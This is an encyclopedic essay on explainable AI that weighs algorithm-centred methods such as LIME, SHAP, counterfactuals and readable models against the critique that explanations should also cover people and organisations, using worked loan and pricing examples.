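# Algorithm-centred explainable AI and the critique that it leaves out people and organisations

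## What explainable AI is and how the algorithm became the thing explained

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. It draws on machine learning, human-computer interaction and psychology. It typically produces techniques that give some account of how a model arrived at an output, such as a diagnosis or a credit score. Demand for these techniques rose as healthcare, finance and criminal justice adopted models that even their developers could not follow step by step.

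Most explainable AI research is algorithm-centred, meaning that it studies only the model's inputs, internal workings and outputs. Critics, mainly from human-computer interaction and the social study of technology, think this focus is too narrow. People who work with a model make sense of its output partly through their colleagues, their employers and the rules they work under.

### Black boxes and two ways around them

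In this field, a model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. Developers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit past examples. A lender might train a model on records of 50,000 old loans, each listing the borrower's income, debts, years in the job and whether they repaid. The trained model then uses a new applicant's details to estimate the chance of default.

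How readable a model is depends on its form. A model with four weights fits on an index card, but one that combines hundreds of decision trees does not, and neither does a neural network with millions of parameters. An engineer can print every number in one of these larger models and still not know why one applicant scored worse than another. Researchers call such a model a black box, even if nothing about it is secret, because it is too complex to follow. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that opacity also depends on who is looking: developers may understand the computation while a physician sees no link to medical knowledge and a layperson can't make sense of it at all.

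Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, sort the remedies for opaque models into two groups. Developers can choose a directly readable model, such as a small decision tree, a list of rules or a linear regression. Alternatively, they can keep the opaque model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training without changing the model.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, is a well-known post hoc method. To explain why a model refused an applicant, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and runs each one through the model. It then fits a simple linear model to the results and uses its weights, such as those for debts and job tenure, as the explanation. This is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to the output. Other post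 hoc methods train a small decision tree to imitate the whole model, or search for the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output (a counterfactual explanation).

Post hoc methods mostly approximate the model they explain. Liao and Varshney acknowledge that the approximation will leave out some corner cases and may misdescribe what the model computes. People usually choose an opaque model over a readable one because opaque models tend to predict better, although readable models can perform comparably on well-structured data with meaningful inputs. Liao and Varshney also give two practical reasons for choosing an opaque model, that preparing its inputs often takes less human effort and that someone already sells or shares one ready-made.

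### One refused loan, three boundaries

The system boundary determines what counts as part of the system to be explained. Suppose a lender turns an applicant down and she asks why.

An explanation that covers only the model explains its output. Suppose a model returned a 31% chance of default for a loan applicant. Her debts and her eight months in the job raised the figure, and her income lowered it. If that attribution is accurate, it is a decent explanation of why the figure was 31%.

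The loan officer who read the 31% score decided to refuse the loan, and he could have approved it anyway. Perhaps he refused because the last borrower he approved despite a similar score stopped paying, or perhaps because he had never seen the model go wrong on salaried applicants. An explanation of the refusal therefore has to include the officer's reasons, which a ranking of the model's inputs cannot show.

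The view can be widened again to include the whole lender. After a year of losses, a risk committee set the cut-off at 25%. Exceptions need a manager's signature, and an appeals desk reopens cases when applicants send new documents. Under last year's cut-off, the same model and officer might well have led to a loan.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, make a related distinction between an AI model and an AI system. The system may combine several models, the logic that connects predictions to actions, and business rules such as black lists and white lists. It is broader than the model but still much narrower than the lender, which includes staff and an appeals process. They also distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The second question is about the world, and explaining an accurate model may not answer it,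 because the model can predict from proxies that don't cause anyone to default. So the thing explained can be a model's output, a person's decision or an outcome in the world, and a good explanation of one may be useless for another.

The narrow boundary is hard to keep to in practice. Martens and colleagues use the counterfactual "had your income been above $3,000, you would have been approved" to show how an explanation can leak a bank's confidential threshold. The example also shows that a statement about approval depends on a cut-off, which lenders often set as policy rather than derive from training.

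### MYCIN

Explaining a program by its own contents predates today's machine learning. MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group built in the 1970s, advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. It relied on if-then rules rather than a trained model, and the team had drawn those rules from medical experts.

The explanation component began as a debugging aid. MYCIN's builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command, which displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule that had prompted the program's current question. In their weekly meetings, the builders noticed that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician, so they wrote a translator. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, which a user could repeat to climb the chain of reasoning, and added HOW to go down it. In *Methods for Generating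 Explanations* (1977), Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote that their motive was acceptance, since both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. A later survey of 200 physicians supported this claim, as good explanations ranked first among the requirements for an acceptable consultation system.

Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), reprinted part of a session in which MYCIN's question is whether the patient is a "compromised host". The user types WHY, and the reply is that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. The user types WHY again, and the reply is that this bears on whether the patient has received corticosteroids. After a third WHY, the reply is that steroids would point to certain bacteria as the cause of the meningitis. Each reply consists of a rule, its number and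 the goal the rule serves.

Clancey wanted to use MYCIN's explanations to teach medical students, but was surprised by how little they could do. One rule excludes tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the program did not record that reason. When a student wondered why the program asked one question before another, the true answer was often that the builders had typed in the rules in that order. The builders found more problems when they reviewed MYCIN's poor answers to users. The program did not keep track of the conversation, and a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the user knew, what the consultation had already established about the patient, and what had been discussed earlier.

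So by the early 1980s, a team whose rules anyone could read had found that a trace of the program's steps was not enough. Some of what users needed was medical knowledge that the program did not contain, and some of it depended on who was asking. This is not yet an argument about organisations. It also doesn't show that people supply what programs lack, since Clancey reports that physicians very often couldn't say why the rules they themselves followed were correct.

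### The DARPA programme

In August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a four-year programme on explainable AI. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA argued that machine learning had improved performance but removed the readable trace of a system's reasoning. The programme's goal was to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the new systems. The name was older than the programme, as the call's reference list includes a 2006 paper on "explainable artificial intelligence systems".

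DARPA divided the problem into three parts: how to produce more explainable models, how to design the interface that presents an explanation, and what makes an explanation work psychologically. It asked for multiple teams that would each build both models and interfaces, and planned for at least one team to work on the psychology. Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that eleven teams ended up working on models and interfaces and one on the psychology.

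The ratio understates how much attention the programme gave to people. Gunning, who managed it, and Aha wrote that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but that the test of an explanation is how it helps its users. The evaluation plan had people perform tasks with full, partial and no explanations, and compared them with people using an ordinary opaque system. The measures covered user satisfaction, the accuracy of the user's mental picture of the system, task performance and whether the user trusted the system when it deserved trust.

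DARPA did fix in advance who would receive the explanation and what it would be about. The recipient was one person with a task, for example an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue. When bidders asked how expert this person would be, DARPA replied in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that the user would know the subject area but not machine learning, and that developers need not tailor explanations to the user's expertise. The subject of the explanation was the model ("explaining machine learning models to end users"). The scheme gave no role to the analyst's colleagues or to the agency that acts on her report.

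Post hoc methods then spread fast. Afroogh and colleagues credit DARPA with pushing them into the mainstream and say that readable models became something of an afterthought. But DARPA had planned to fund readable models as one of three strategies, alongside modified neural networks and probing black boxes from outside. Afroogh and colleagues also say that the programme funded LIME, which seems inconsistent with DARPA's call for proposals, since the call cites LIME as existing work. DARPA argued for probing from outside because such techniques could apply to almost any machine-learning application. That seems a likelier cause of their success than any one funder. A method that needs only inputs and outputs works on both a bank's model and a hospital's, and developers can package it in a toolkit. European data protection law, which some read as granting a right to explanation, gave companies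 a reason to want such a toolkit.

By 2020 the literature visibly leaned towards technical work. Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020), in *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)*, searched seven databases for papers from 2016 onwards, found 221 and kept 64. They trace the field to computer scientists who were building technical solutions, and report, without giving a number, that few papers brought social considerations into the technical models they presented. Their selection probably understates the lean towards technical work, because they had already discarded purely technical papers that didn't discuss why anyone needs explanations.

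### Why the algorithm?

DARPA gave the best-documented reason for focusing on the algorithm, and it is a substantive one that critics need to answer. Its programme concentrated on machine-learned components because they were both the most critical and the most opaque parts of the new systems. Lenders, for example, had officers and committees long before they had neural networks, and the model was the new part that nobody could read. Liao and Varshney are sympathetic to the critics and want XAI to cover training data, performance and uncertainty too, but they limit their survey of techniques to how the model works because that is commonly where the technical difficulty is.

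Other proposed reasons have more to do with convenience. One is that researchers can query a model thousands of times in an afternoon, which they can't do with a credit committee. LIME only needs to be able to run the model, and MYCIN's first explanations displayed rules that the program already contained. These examples show that models were easy to access, but we can only infer that researchers chose to study them for that reason. The inference is fairly safe for MYCIN, because its builders describe the sequence of events themselves.

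User studies also cost more than automated tests. DARPA expected developers to run fully automated tests "immediately and often", quick online studies with paid participants perhaps monthly, and intensive studies of people doing complex tasks once a year. Gerlings and colleagues describe a standard classification of evaluations in which trials with real end users cost the most and evaluations without people cost the least. This difference gives researchers a reason to avoid user studies, but neither source documents whether it affected what they chose to study.

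A third suggestion is that machine-learning conferences and journals reward new methods more than studies of how people use them. This is plausible, but it is conjecture. Testing it would require data such as acceptance rates for the two kinds of paper at the same venues.

Martens and colleagues blame researchers' own interests for the focus on algorithms, and repeat a jibe common among critics about "inmates running the asylum". They qualify the charge with "arguably" and do not measure it. Liao and Varshney make the milder, compatible claim that many techniques were developed primarily to help developers and AI researchers inspect models. If so, those techniques may have served their first users well, and the problems may have begun when other people started using them.

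Defenders of algorithm-centred explanation hold that the model is the opaque part of the system, that researchers can check claims about it, and that explaining it is useful regardless of the setting in which it is used. Critics hold that people rely on their own knowledge, their colleagues and their organisation when they act on a model's output, so an explanation of the model alone leaves out much of what they need.

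Five questions divide the two sides:

1. Do explanations of a model improve the decisions that people make with it?
2. Does what people need to know lie outside the model?
3. Should researchers judge an explanation by its accuracy about the model or by what it does for its reader?
4. Is information about people and organisations an explanation, or some other useful thing?
5. Does the critique, which grew up around scores and classifications, hold for large language models?

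## The case for explaining the algorithm

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), is another popular feature attribution method besides LIME. It borrows a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for splitting a team's joint earnings when each member's worth depends on who else is on the team. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the team and its output as the earnings.

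### Dividing a price between two inputs

An invented model recommends prices to the sales staff of a software company. Its two inputs are the cost of providing the product and the seller's sales quota. Its average recommendation across all past quotes is $80, but for one quote it recommends $100. Someone who knew only that product's cost would expect $90, and someone who knew only that seller's quota would expect $84. How much of the $20 above average comes from cost?

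How much each input contributes to the price depends on which we add first. If we add cost first, the price rises from $80 to $90, and adding quota then raises it to $100. If we add quota first, the price rises from $80 to $84, and adding cost then raises it to $100. So cost contributes $10 in one order and $16 in the other. Shapley's solution averages each input's contribution over the two orders, which gives cost (10 + 16)/2 = $13 and quota (4 + 10)/2 = $7. Together these equal the $20 rise from the baseline.

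For a model with *M* inputs, the credit for input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in *S*. The bracket is what *i* adds to that group. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, so a plain average was enough above.

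Lundberg and Lee's main theorem gives a reason to prefer Shapley's split to any other. Among methods that work by adding up credits, it is the only one that meets three conditions. First, the baseline and the credits must add up to the output. Second, an absent input must get no credit. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its credit must not fall. LIME also works by adding up credits, but its settings were chosen by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee show that it can break the first or third condition.

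In practice, SHAP has to estimate the credits, because the formula needs an expected output for every group of inputs, and twenty inputs make more than a million groups. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so SHAP gets the $90 above by filling in quotas from other records and averaging the results. A common shortcut is to draw those quotas as if they were unrelated to cost. If the company gives expensive products only to sellers with high quotas, the shortcut runs the model on combinations of cost and quota that never occur in its business, and the credits partly reflect how the model behaves on those combinations.

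The $13 helps explain why the model recommended $100 when its average recommendation is $80. It doesn't show whether $100 is a good price or whether the customer will pay it.

### Counterfactuals and readable models

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) illustrate counterfactual explanations with an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received one on £45,000. Making the smallest change that alters the result gives what they call the closest possible world. They admit that the smallest change isn't always the most useful one to describe, since people can't alter some facts about themselves, and they suggest giving applicants several counterfactuals to choose from.

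A loan applicant may want to understand a decision, contest it or do better next time. Wachter and colleagues argue that she can do so without learning the model's internal logic, which the lender may want to keep secret. But the counterfactual explanation she gets is still about the model. If the model gave better scores to Capricorns, her date of birth would be a correct counterfactual explanation of her score, even though the rule makes no sense.

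The other option is a model that needs no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS finds such lists by minimising the share of training cases misclassified plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a further rule must correct at least 1% of the cases to be included. Lundberg and Lee accept this approach where it works: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

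### Five assumptions

These methods, and their inventors' claims about them, depend on five assumptions. Few researchers would accept all five. Afroogh and colleagues also list five "false assumptions", which overlap with these mainly on trust.

1. The model's output is what needs explaining. SHAP decomposes the $100 recommendation, and the manager who set the quota appears only as a number. Rudin draws the same line when she writes that "explanation" in this field means an account of how a model works and not of how the world works.

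2. A good explanation does not depend on its audience. No term in the Shapley formula stands for a reader, so a data scientist and a new salesperson both get $13 and $7. Liao and Varshney reject this assumption outright. They hold that the effectiveness of an explanation lies in how the recipient perceives it and is no intrinsic property of the model.

3. Opacity is the main obstacle. Lundberg and Lee motivate SHAP by the difficulty that even experts have in interpreting the most accurate models. This covers only one kind of opacity, though. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks from its documentation that it would be quite readable if the company published it.

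4. Understanding the model leads to well-placed trust and better decisions. Correct interpretation, in Lundberg and Lee's words, "engenders appropriate user trust". LIME's inventors imagine a doctor who sees that sneezing and headache counted towards a prediction of flu while the absence of fatigue counted against it, and who can then decide sensibly whether to believe the prediction. These are claims about readers, which only experiments on users can test.

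5. An explanation made for one setting serves another. Post hoc methods do travel well between models. It's easy to slide from there to the idea that the resulting chart travels too, from the developer's screen to the customer's letter. Martens and colleagues list a SHAP chart sent to a lay applicant as the reason for a refusal among their examples of bad explanations.

### Claims that someone can check

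The best argument for focusing on the algorithm is that it is a definite object, so people can test claims about it. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) defines an explanation as a hypothesis about what the model does, and a good explanation as one that predicts the model's outputs. Suppose a model seems to tell cows from camels, but further probing suggests that it ignores the animal and separates meadows from deserts. Anyone can test that hypothesis by giving the model pictures of cows in deserts. By this standard, "the model is accurate because a famous pathologist developed it" is a bad explanation because it doesn't describe how the model functions.

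A loan officer's reasons are much harder to test than an explanation of an algorithm, since nobody can show him the same applicant with one detail changed and have him forget the first visit. Defenders of algorithm-centred work can accept that the officer's reasons matter and still argue that researchers should begin with the algorithm, where they can catch their own mistakes.

Some of these claims are much easier to check than others, however. Checking "With £45,000 she would have got the loan" takes one run of the model. To check "Her debts mattered more than her income", one must first define "mattered", and SHAP and LIME use different definitions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes measuring faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can't observe a language model's decision process directly and must rely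 on proxies whose results vary across tasks and models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) had already recommended treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and judging it separately from how convincing people find the explanation.

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, thinks explanations can be measured against a correct one, the causal model of the system, although that model is very hard to obtain. Many researchers conclude that no correct explanation exists. If Karimi is right, explaining the algorithm does have the advantage of a definite object, but the field has so far gained only part of that advantage.

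### What developers and auditors need

Someone repairing a model needs to know the real reasons for its predictions, including bad ones. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) give a detailed example in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They merged 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 images from a newer public collection on GitHub to imitate the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when scans of infected patients were scarce. They ran the images through PubMedCLIP, an existing model that turns a medical image into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on those numbers to detect COVID-19. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the positive and negative classes.

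Despite this figure, the classifier had a serious fault. It got every NIH image right but wrongly flagged 40% of the GitHub images without COVID-19 as positive. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, a method that takes two images a model represents as similar and traces the similarity back to pairs of features in them. For pairs of COVID-19 scans, the similarity came from text printed on both images. PubMedCLIP had learned to match images with captions, and text in an image is useful for that.

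A breakdown of the errors by source would have exposed the 40% without any explanation method, but only if somebody had known that the source mattered and had kept the labels. It would not have pointed to the lettering. This was also a simulation by researchers, so it shows that an explanation can reveal such a fault but gives little evidence of how often hospitals find one this way.

The same study has a second example in which the explanation came before the failure. A simple model for spotting manufacturing defects did well on standard test images, but the explanation showed that it relied partly on very fine image detail unrelated to the defects. Kauffmann and colleagues then replaced the software that shrinks the images with a better version, which smooths such detail away. The model went from missing 4% of defects to missing 26%, even though the images had improved. This is among the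 strongest evidence for the view that explanations are testable claims.

People also seem to use explanations mostly for debugging. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey in which organisations often used explanations internally for troubleshooting and did not show them to users. Afroogh and colleagues want to give up on explaining black boxes to end users, but they agree that developers have benefited and want to keep that work under another name.

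An auditor has even more reason to insist on the real reasons, because a wrong explanation can lead them to fault a fair model or approve a biased one. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that this doesn't follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation can use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history. She argues only that ProPublica's approximation couldn't establish whether COMPAS depends on race, and doesn't claim to know that it ignores race.

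### Readers nobody foresaw

A lender that stores an accurate record of how its model scored each applicant doesn't know who will want it later. In three years it might be a court, or a researcher with a question nobody has thought of yet. An explanation the lender wrote to reassure customers will be of little use to either. This is one reason to get the account of the model right before considering who will read it.

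This argument about design has limits. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider a regulator who asks whether a hiring model treats one sex unfairly, a physician who asks whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer who wants to know which inputs she can drop. They conclude that no single explanation can answer all three. An accurate record remains true whoever reads it, but it may not answer an unexpected reader's question.

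Defenders can answer that adapting a technical explanation to its reader is a job for somebody else, such as an interface designer or a doctor talking to a patient. Liao and Varshney are open to a version of this, and describe approximate explanations as a kind of translation between a model and a person who have access to different things. The translation can go wrong. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) examines the use of generative AI as the translator, and the experts it quotes warned that such a system can say something false, or add something correct that played no part in the original classification. The study also found that users could not understand technical explanations even when these were correct, and that they never asked for the algorithm's mechanics. The first finding supports the case for a translator, but the second is harder for defenders to answer,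 because it suggests that users may have wanted a different explanation altogether.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin agrees that the model's real reasons matter and argues on that basis against post hoc explanation. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be the same model in readable form, and nobody would need the black box. So an explanation of a true black box "must be wrong" somewhere. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it usually can't tell whether her case is one of them.

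This argument applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model, such as a small decision tree that imitates a neural network. A statement about part of the model's behaviour, such as the £45,000 counterfactual, can be true without being a copy of the model. Rudin objects that partial explanations leave out too much. She gives the example of an image classifier whose heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced a label, look nearly the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The heat maps don't show the viewer how the network used those parts.

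She also has practical objections, which reach somewhat beyond the model. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current offence into account, so judges have to add it themselves and may not know that it is missing. With a readable model, they could see the gap. COMPAS also has more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of questionnaires contain an error. The three-rule CORELS list uses only age, sex and prior offences, and its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, are similar to those of COMPAS. She finds counterfactuals unsatisfactory too, partly because the smallest change that would alter the result may differ from one person to the next.

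She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

All this depends on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth and says that with structured data and meaningful inputs there is often no significant difference. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results and then fixing the data helped more than any choice of algorithm. In her experience, which is broad but still one researcher's, no high-stakes problem has required a black box.

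More recent comparisons mostly find that readable models lose little accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 drug-research tasks, in which readable models were less accurate than opaque ones but the loss was limited, and a public-policy study that found no direct trade-off. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had a 0.917 chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, compared with 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per input. A predictor built from the black box's explanations was nearly as accurate as the black box itself. So, at least on those datasets, the explanations were less inaccurate than Rudin's argument might suggest.

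Applying Rudin's proposal requires deciding whether 0.900 counts as performing equally well, and the answer probably differs between a bail hearing and a credit card application. Rudin concedes that readable models also take effort to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which ran sixteen kinds of readable model on 216 datasets, found that those designed to be as sparse as possible took significantly longer to train. That extra work is a weak excuse for not using readable models in decisions about someone's liberty, as Rudin says.

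### Calls for a definition of correctness

Haufe and colleagues complain that, with both SHAP and readable models, researchers invent a method first and look for uses afterwards, so the method defines the problem it solves. LIME's inventors, for example, never specified which features it should highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important.

In their own example, a disease depends on how far a patient's blood pressure is above the normal level for her age, and is equally common at every age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the norm is 115 at age 30 and 130 at age 60. A reading of 140 is then 25 too high for the younger patient and 10 too high for the older one. A good model has to use age to subtract the norm, so an attribution method gives age some credit. This describes the model accurately, but a doctor who takes it to mean that age is a risk factor for the disease would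 be wrong. Statisticians call an input like age in this example a suppressor variable.

Haufe and colleagues therefore propose that, at minimum, a method should mark an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the thing the model predicts. LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and several other popular methods fail this condition. Readable models have the same trouble, because the best linear model in such a case also puts weight on age. A reader can see the weight but can't tell what it is for without knowing how the data arose. This is a serious problem for the idea that simplicity alone makes a model interpretable.

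The proposed remedy has six steps. Researchers would find out what the users of an explanation need to know, turn that need into a formal problem, design a method for it, analyse the method mathematically, and test it on data where the right answer is known. They would improve secondary qualities such as robustness only after those five steps. To create such test data, one group added artificial lesions to real brain scans, so that it knew which parts of each image an explanation should pick out.

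Formal definitions aren't new to the field. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) surveys a line of work on explanations with mathematical guarantees, and says that handling more complex models would take significantly better tools for reasoning about neural networks. What is striking about the recent calls is how much room they make for the audience:

- *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for an audience and a purpose. The model counts as explainable if the representation is accurate, the audience can understand it and it fulfils the purpose.
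- *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) requires "provably correct information" that measurably helps a member of the target group to understand.
- *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) has a checklist for papers in the field, which covers precise definitions, falsifiable claims and tests of faithfulness, and also trials with people in the setting where they would use the explanation.

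The people who ask for the most rigour no longer assume that a good explanation is independent of its audience. Haufe and colleagues go further and say that explaining the model alone is not enough for most of the purposes people have in mind. However, they want to add the data and the process that generated it, and do not mention organisational bodies such as a risk committee.

### What the case can do without

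The case for explaining the algorithm doesn't depend on most of the five assumptions. Opacity only has to be a real obstacle, not the main one, and it was real for anyone who tried to work out why the COVID-19 classifier failed. An explanation doesn't have to suit every audience, as long as its accuracy doesn't depend on who reads it. A method can move from a bank to a hospital without assuming that its explanations will still hold, provided that someone checks them again there.

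The case for explaining the algorithm depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model's output is worth explaining in its own right, even if other things need explaining too. The second is that researchers can establish, at least roughly, how the model produced that output. If they couldn't, developers would be debugging from false explanations. Readable models are built to meet this second condition. For large neural networks, it is still partly a hope, which mechanistic interpretability tries to fulfil by looking for the internal parts and steps behind a network's behaviour.

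Only some uses of explanations depend on the assumption about trust and decisions. Kauffmann and colleagues didn't need it, because they were looking for a fault and found one. A company that shows SHAP values to its sales staff relies on it, because the company assumes they will set better prices once they know that $13 came from cost and $7 from quota.

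## The case that people and organisations belong in the explanation

A salesperson who learns that cost added $13 to a recommended price and that her quota added $7 may still not have the answer she wanted. Critics of algorithm-centred explanation give two reasons. The first is that a list of each factor's contribution does not reflect how people ask for explanations and judge them. The second is that her colleagues know much of what she needs in order to act on the price, and the model contains none of it. Although some of the same researchers make both criticisms, a developer can address much of the first by explaining the same model better, while addressing the second would mean extending the system boundary to include the organisation.

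### Researchers as their own audience

Alan Cooper thought that programs were often hard to use because programmers designed them for themselves, and he called this the inmates running the asylum. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) argued that explainable AI was going the same way, because the experts who understood the models best were deciding what made a good explanation, and they are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful.

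One review tested the criticism that explainable AI research leaves out people by examining the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, which researchers in the field had compiled. Of the 17 papers that were on topic, 11 cited no experimental research on how people explain things, and only one based its method on such research. Four of the 14 papers that had something to evaluate used data on human behaviour.

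Miller and colleagues call this a light scan and don't claim that it represents the field. It also measures where researchers got their ideas, not whether their methods work. LIME scored zero for its sources, yet Miller and colleagues praise it and point out that its inventors ran their own experiments with people. They don't want every paper to include a user study, and they welcome DARPA's plans for human evaluation.

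### How people explain things to each other

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It concentrates on everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened, and reports four findings.

The most important point is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they only mention the first. Miller calls the thing that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either.

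Explanations are also selective. Hardly anyone wants every cause of an event, so an explainer picks one or two, and tends to favour recent causes over distant ones and abnormal causes over normal ones. Explanations are social, in that one person passes knowledge to another and fits it to what she thinks the other already believes. Liao and Varshney conclude from these two properties that explainable AI is partly a problem of interaction, since a fixed chart can't respond to a follow-up question. Miller also finds that people get little from probabilities. Someone who wants to know why isn't satisfied to hear that most animals with eight legs are spiders, unless a cause comes with it.

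Miller concludes that extracting and displaying the causes of a model's decision is not enough to explain it. He calls this step causal attribution and thinks it is in many cases the easiest part of the problem, because the causes are well understood and accessible inside the model. That description fits a program like MYCIN much better than a large neural network, for which researchers have had trouble establishing whether an attribution is faithful.

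There are two other reasons for caution. The studies Miller surveyed are mostly about people explaining things to people. It's reasonable to infer that people want the same from software, because they tend to treat artificial agents as if they had human traits, but the inference needs its own evidence. Philosophers also disagree about how widely the contrastive account applies. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think that some questions have no foil and come from curiosity about how a fact fits into the world.

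Designing explanations around the psychology also carries a risk. Miller and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred simple explanations to more probable ones. Miller accepts that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes win trust better than the true cause, a possibility that would alarm an auditor.

### This year's price and last year's

Van Bouwel and Weber's classification includes the question of why an object has one property now when it had another before. A seller asks this when a client complains that the price has gone up.

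Suppose that last year the invented pricing model recommended $85, instead of $100, for the same product and client. The cost of providing the product was the same, but the seller's quota was lower. The table gives the SHAP credits for both years.

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recommendation | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| Credit to cost | $13 | $13 | $0 |
| Credit to quota | −$8 | $7 | $15 |
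| Recommended price | $85 | $100 | $15 |

Cost is at the top of this year's list of credits, so a seller who relied on the list would tell the client that costs were to blame for the increase. She would be wrong, because all $15 comes from her quota. The list correctly answers "why $100 rather than the average?", but neither she nor the client asked that question.

An engineer can fix this using only the model, either by subtracting one year's credits from the other's or by running SHAP with last year's quote as the baseline. Cost is the same in both quotes, so it then gets no credit and quota gets the full $15. It is harder to find out which contrast the seller has in mind, since she may only type "why $100?". Miller regards this as the main challenge that contrastive explanation poses for AI.

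At least one group of researchers thinks an algorithm can already meet all three of Miller's best-known conditions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a method for robots that make plans, called model reconciliation. The explanation tells the user where her beliefs about the robot's task differ from the robot's model of it. It is contrastive because the plan she expected serves as the foil, selective because it leaves out details that don't matter to the difference, and social in the sense that it takes her beliefs into account. The method does not include her colleagues or employer. If "social" means only taking the user's beliefs into account, a developer can accept Miller's whole account and still limit the explanation to the algorithm.

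But comparing the model's two outputs helps the seller only if the same model produced both, and if last year's price was the one the model recommended. Perhaps the company retrained the model in the spring, after a year of shortages. Identical inputs could then produce a different price because of the new data and someone's decision to retrain. Or perhaps the model also recommended $100 last year, and a manager took off $15 to keep the client. In that case the model has not changed, and no analysis of it could explain why the price went up.

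### Starting from the user's question

If a good explanation depends on the question, a design team should presumably collect the questions first. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) set out to help teams do this. (This is Sarah Miller, who worked at IBM with the other two, not Tim Miller.) They first listed questions that existing methods could answer, such as why the model made a prediction, why it didn't make a different one, and what would happen if an input changed. They then added questions about the training data, the output and the model's performance, for a total of nine categories. Finally, they interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM about what their users asked.

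The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fell into the nine categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be generally useful. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system would change over time, requests to define terms, and questions about other people's experience with the system. The researchers suggested that a system might answer that last kind with "social explanations" about what happened to other users.

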